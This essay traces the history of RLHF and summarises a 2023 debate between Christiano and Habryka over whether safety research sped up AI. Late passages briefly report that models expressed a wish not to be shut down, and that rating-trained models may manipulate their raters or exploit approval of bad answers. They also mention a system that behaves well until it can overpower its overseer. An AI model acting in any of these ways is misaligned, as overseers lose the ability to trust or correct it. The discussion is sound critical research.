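The name RLHF came from AI companies. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic, the InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so the name started in a small circle of people training language models. In 2016, Christiano had tried a different name, "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", for a setting where an agent gets feedback on only some of its experience. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed the idea under that name, but the name seems to have fallen out of use.

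The 2017 paper describes its subject as preference-based reinforcement learning, but later papers often cite it as a founding work on RLHF. Earlier papers on the same subject are still known as work on preference-based reinforcement learning.

### What the name covers

How old RLHF is depends on how one defines it. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers tend to associate RLHF with reward models and deep neural networks, and PbRL with older methods that learn a policy directly from preferences. In 2020, Jeon and others went further and limited PbRL to direct methods. This division makes reward models look newer than they are, since most of the methods in Wirth's survey already learned a utility function.

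Kaufmann and colleagues prefer a broad definition, in which RLHF covers any human feedback that defines an RL agent's objective. PbRL is then the part of RLHF that uses comparisons and rankings. The rest includes approval, numerical scores, corrections, advice about what to do next, comments in ordinary language, and signals people give unintentionally. This definition also covers the feedback LambdaMOO users gave Cobot in 2000 by hugging and spanking it.

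Their own survey, however, uses narrower criteria. The agent must learn about its objective only from a reward model, the reward model must learn from people while training continues, and the agent must be able to continue without waiting for their feedback. Cobot had no reward model. TAMER's trainer had to watch the agent live, and Akrour's robots needed each new ranking before they could choose what to show next. The 2017 system meets all the criteria, because the agent kept training while a contractor compared clips. The survey therefore supports dating RLHF to either 2000 or 2017, depending on how broadly the term is defined.

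### Where the published histories begin

Several histories of RLHF appeared in 2023, soon after ChatGPT drew attention to it. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023) starts with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to teach a machine much as one teaches a child. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) starts with revealed preference theory, in which economists infer people's goals from their behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) goes back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, whose advice was to consider how probable an outcome is as well as how good or bad it would be.

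In his later textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert again looks for the method's origins in economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as in recent papers. The table shows where some of these accounts, and two by OpenAI researchers, place the first work on training machines from human judgements.

| Account | Earliest work | Role of the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
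| OpenAI's announcement, 2017 | unnamed earlier research | a step towards safe AI |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | the 2017 paper | origin of the method |
| Casper and colleagues | 2007 and 2008, including TAMER | popularised today's standard method |
| Lambert and colleagues | 2017 | early work, alongside Wirth's survey |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 2001, and 2011 for the modern form | often cited as a founding work |
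| Lambert's teaching slides | TAMER, 2008 | the next step, with comparisons of Atari clips |

Lambert and colleagues list Wirth's survey as early work on RLHF. The survey appeared in 2017, but the papers it reviews go back to 2011, so a reader who goes only by publication dates could wrongly conclude that the academic field and the OpenAI project began together.

They also trace the use of RLHF on language models to Leike's 2018 paper on reward modelling, which they describe as exploring how value alignment might scale. This account matches the laboratories' long-term plans better than the chronology, since OpenAI's failed language prototype and Nguyen's work on translation both date from mid-2017, before the paper.

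Lambert and colleagues, however, were less concerned with priority than with finding assumptions that RLHF had inherited from older fields, so Bentham matters more for their purpose than Akrour. In control theory, where much of RL's mathematics comes from, an engineer can often say exactly what the best outcome is, such as using the least energy. Preferences have no such fixed optimum, and they change over time. Some economists doubt that anyone can measure them properly, since people also have preferences about their own preferences.

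Three months after ChatGPT's release, more people already knew the name RLHF than understood the method. Liu, for example, describes it as giving the agent human feedback in addition to a reward signal. That fits the robot in Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, but not the 2017 system, whose agent trained only on rewards predicted from people's choices.

None of these histories credits AI safety researchers with the original idea. Casper and colleagues come closest to dividing the credit fairly when they say the 2017 paper played a key role in drawing deep RL researchers' attention to human feedback.

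Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the founders of PbRL, co-wrote both the 2011 paper from Darmstadt and Marburg and the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues. The survey calls RLHF an important early step towards aligning agents with human values, while acknowledging a debate about how well it works. It doesn't treat the new name as an appropriation. Hüllermeier's 2012 paper with Fürnkranz had not mentioned alignment. By the time of the survey, the vocabulary of AI safety had reached people who started working on the method for other reasons.

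### Why safety researchers got the credit

Citations are a better explanation than ChatGPT's fame for why people credit RLHF to safety research. InstructGPT cites the 2017 paper, which OpenAI and DeepMind had presented as safety research five years before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's fame led many people to ask where RLHF came from, but it could just as well have led them to credit Knox and Stone.

People on safety teams deserve credit for making the method work with deep neural networks, and then with large language models. It is a mistake to say they invented it, and the 2017 paper does not claim that they did.

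The word "alignment" made the mistake easier to make. Casper and colleagues introduce RLHF as a technique for training AI systems to align with human goals, a description that would also fit a method for teaching a robot vacuum cleaner. Liu cites a 2022 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that counts reward learning as one of the three main areas of AI safety research, along with robustness and interpretability. Classifying papers by topic can't show why anyone wrote them. A Darmstadt paper about learning rewards from comparisons could count as safety research even if its authors had never thought about advanced AI.

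The change of name probably mattered less. A search for "RLHF" misses the early papers, but Casper and colleagues still found TAMER, and Kaufmann and colleagues still found PbRL. The new name more likely misled people who never looked at the technical literature.

Textbook explanations have since moved away from safety. Lambert calls RLHF "an important technical and storytelling tool" for deploying the latest systems. A slide on why people made RLHF gives the reason that many objectives are easy for people to judge but hard to write as an exact reward function, which Akrour could have given in 2011. Lambert adds that, for language models, predicting the next word is a different task from being an assistant. Outside the field, the older attribution persists, as when Axios credited Christiano in 2026.

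### Was RLHF bound to happen?

In early 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF against people in the AI safety community who thought it had done more harm than good. Their main complaint was that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer.

Christiano replied that RLHF had not yet mattered much to AI companies' income. He thought that training a model to imitate good responses worked nearly as well, and that companies could fix the most obvious faults with cruder techniques. He expected RLHF to become more valuable over time, but thought this also made it more certain that somebody else would have developed it.

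He also made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had perhaps put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He guessed that this work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

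Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. By his count, a year and a half had passed between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities-focused laboratory building its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Counted from GPT-3's first release in mid-2020, the gap was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case.

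Habryka recalled safety researchers telling him earlier not to worry, because if language models needed RLHF to succeed commercially, people who wanted commercial success would already be working on it. He thought ChatGPT had refuted this. He also complained that some of the same people had defended their research by saying it might not happen without them.

Christiano disagreed about what had made ChatGPT popular. OpenAI had released two closely related models in 2022, text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. He thought three other things mattered much more:

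- OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users, whereas it had offered the earlier models mainly to software developers.
- Anybody could try it easily.
- Most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved, or even how good GPT-3 already was.

Christiano thought a chatbot trained only on well-written example conversations would have had a very similar effect to one trained with RLHF. Habryka doubted that anyone could have written suitable examples so easily. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said offensive things, which a company has to prevent, and that RLHF gave much finer control over this. Christiano answered that the biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

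They also disagreed about John Schulman, an RL specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would obviously have tried RLHF, or something just as good, without any encouragement. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, because he also cared about safety and might have been persuaded not to pursue RLHF. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced.

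### The case of Bing's chatbot

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive behaviour. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without RLHF. If the guess was right, Habryka argued, the choice between the two methods determined whether a company could sell the product.

The account of Sydney's training was only a guess. Another participant pointed out that other models trained without RLHF, including text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did, which suggested that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of Sydney's behaviour came from the absence of RLHF.

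The episode does show why average quality may be the wrong measure. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that RLHF might improve good responses only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about the worst thing it might say to a reporter. The two OpenAI models, between which Christiano had seen a modest difference, could therefore differ more in commercial value.

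### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano at first found this completely unreasonable. He pointed out that the discovery of transformers, Google's decisions, the existence of OpenAI and many other things had also affected investment, and that if each got that much credit, the sum would far exceed the total.

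Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that it could vary from year to year by about half, or $100 billion to $250 billion. He attributed about half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, to how well particular products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be between 8% and 20% of the product-driven variation, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. An estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months led him to raise his estimate of its impact by half.

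Christiano had assumed a much smaller total. Once he saw that $10 billion meant an increase of 2% to 5%, he said he could probably agree. He also corrected his own objection about the shares. Independent effects don't add up in the way he had implied. If a hundred separate causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, they partly cancel out, and the typical total variation is

√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion

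Many causes can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without exceeding the variation that people observe.

Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment could bring artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks, or AGI) one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking other effects into account, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

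Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He believed that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, so he multiplied its effect by three to five. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he expected the increase in investment to last, which presumably accounts for the rest of his estimate. He worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks, because he thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the leading laboratories at the time and would make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large companies might welcome regulation that their smaller competitors couldn't afford.

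These figures estimate the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, not of RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, which would put its share at four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought a chatbot trained by imitation would have done about as well, so for him RLHF's share would be close to zero. They therefore disagree more about RLHF than about ChatGPT as a whole, where their estimates were one to four weeks and eight to sixteen. Neither had a model of AI progress to calculate from, and the multiplier of three to five was, as Habryka said, very uncertain.

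### What the university research can settle

Neither side said much about university research, though it is the best available evidence on what would have happened without safety researchers. It supports Christiano's view that RLHF would have come eventually. Akrour's group had trained a robot on a reward learned from comparisons by 2013. Deep TAMER, which the Army funded for practical reasons, came out three months after the 2017 preprint. Böhm's group published its summariser at about the same time as OpenAI's first language-model results in 2019, so it cannot have depended on them, although it did come after the 2017 paper. By then at least three university groups were using human judgements to train text systems. It is hard to imagine that nobody would ever have combined these ideas with a large language model.

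The same research helps him less on the question of timing. Böhm's group used far less human feedback than OpenAI did. No university group could afford to train anything like GPT-3, and none of the groups working on translation or summarisation was trying to build a general assistant. A university group that built a summariser also doesn't meet Habryka's request for an independent team at another capabilities-focused laboratory.

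DeepMind comes closer to an independent case. Its chatbot Sparrow used RLHF in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, but DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper, and Irving had since moved there from OpenAI. Meta is a clearer case because it had no part in that paper. Casper and colleagues list its Llama 2-Chat, along with Google's Bard, among the models trained with RLHF by the middle of 2023, so Meta built such a system within about eight months of ChatGPT's release. By then, however, it had a published recipe and an obvious reason to follow it. Meta's speed shows that other companies could do the engineering, but not when they would have thought it worth doing on their own.

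Results from Christiano's own former team count against his claim that imitation works nearly as well. In both the Reddit summarisation project and InstructGPT, people rated RLHF models above models trained only by imitation. Both comparisons are weakened by the laboratories having spent less on examples to imitate than on the RLHF models. They still show that RLHF improved the text, but they can't establish whether the public would have cared about the difference.

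The safety researchers' work therefore most likely made RLHF for language models arrive earlier, though nobody has measured by how much. A year seems more plausible than a month, given how long the other large companies left it alone, but this depends on why they did. They may have overlooked something valuable, or they may have had little use for it until models were good enough to sell. In the second case, most would have turned to it at about the same time even without the safety researchers' work.

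Christiano preferred to ask how much investment had moved forward and by how long. He thought RLHF could be worth doing early even if it would have come anyway, because an early start gave safety researchers more time to work on whatever comes after it. The harm also depends on how early RLHF came. If it came a year early, safety researchers got an extra year of experience with it, but AI companies also got an extra year of better products.

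### Was the head start worth having?

Christiano thought starting early on RLHF was valuable because of the research it made possible. He argued that it is hard to interest people in a subtle flaw of a method nobody has built, especially when existing systems have plenty of simpler flaws. Building RLHF also lets researchers observe how it fails instead of predicting it. In his view, some older alignment work addressed problems that would arise only if human feedback needed far too many judgements to be practical, so finding out whether it did helped people choose better problems.

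Christiano conceded that the plan had gone less well than he hoped. He had expected methods in which AI systems debate or break a task into parts to start producing interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work didn't do well with GPT-3 either, and seemed to start working only with later models. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others in the meantime and concentrated on work that suited smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

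A related objection is that AI companies were always going to train their systems to do what the companies wanted, so the few safety researchers could have left that work to them and studied how it would fall short. One answer is that this seems obvious only in hindsight. Around 2013, people worried about advanced AI often pictured having to write human values into a reward function by hand, which looked hopeless. If companies now use human feedback by default, and if safety researchers made that happen sooner, then those researchers improved the starting point. The university groups complicate this answer because they had never planned to write the values by hand.

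Critics also feared that RLHF hides problems. A model that learns to avoid responses that look bad may still give bad responses that look fine, and a company that sees no obvious failures may stop looking for the underlying problem. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, or train a model with weak evaluators and check its work with stronger ones. He also thought that without RLHF, companies would hide the same problems with cruder fixes.

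Some preferred to avoid RLHF and work with models that only predict text. They argued that such a model imitates what people write, so its behaviour should stay closer to what one finds in the ordinary world, whereas training on a reward pushes it towards pursuing goals. Their evidence was mixed. One widely discussed example of a model that gave oddly repetitive answers was text-davinci-002, but OpenAI had trained it by imitation rather than RLHF. Anthropic had found that RLHF models expressed a wish not to be shut down, but according to one commenter, large models without RLHF did much the same. Christiano accepted one version of the worry, that a model trained to get high ratings will probably try to get them, if necessary by manipulating the person who gives them.

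Casper and colleagues divided the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better RLHF could solve, and fundamental ones, which would take another method. The tractable problems include evaluators who get tired, have little time or may not represent the people who will use the system. But in one study they cite, people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. A reward model learns what people approve of, even when it isn't good, and RLHF rewards a system for finding such cases. Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and people may rate them more highly for it.

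The university groups had worked mainly on the tractable problems, such as careless answers, while Christiano was already writing about the fundamental ones in his early posts. ChatGPT's success did not solve the fundamental problems and may have made them more pressing. Liu expects RLHF to benefit society overall but warns that it could increase the largest companies' advantage and hasten dangerous capabilities.

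Christiano did not want people to count every improvement in RLHF as an improvement in safety. He asked them to reject "a vague association" between progress on one and progress on the other, and said that research on RLHF needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Making a chatbot more pleasant does not qualify by itself. He gave examples of work that he thought would:

- making a system reliable where even rare failures would be very harmful, or where it can't train on the situations it will face in use
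- getting correct answers to questions that people can't easily check
- fixing cases in which a model seems to know something and doesn't say it, or to know what people want and does something else
- deliberately producing small, harmless examples of a system that behaves well until it can overpower its overseer
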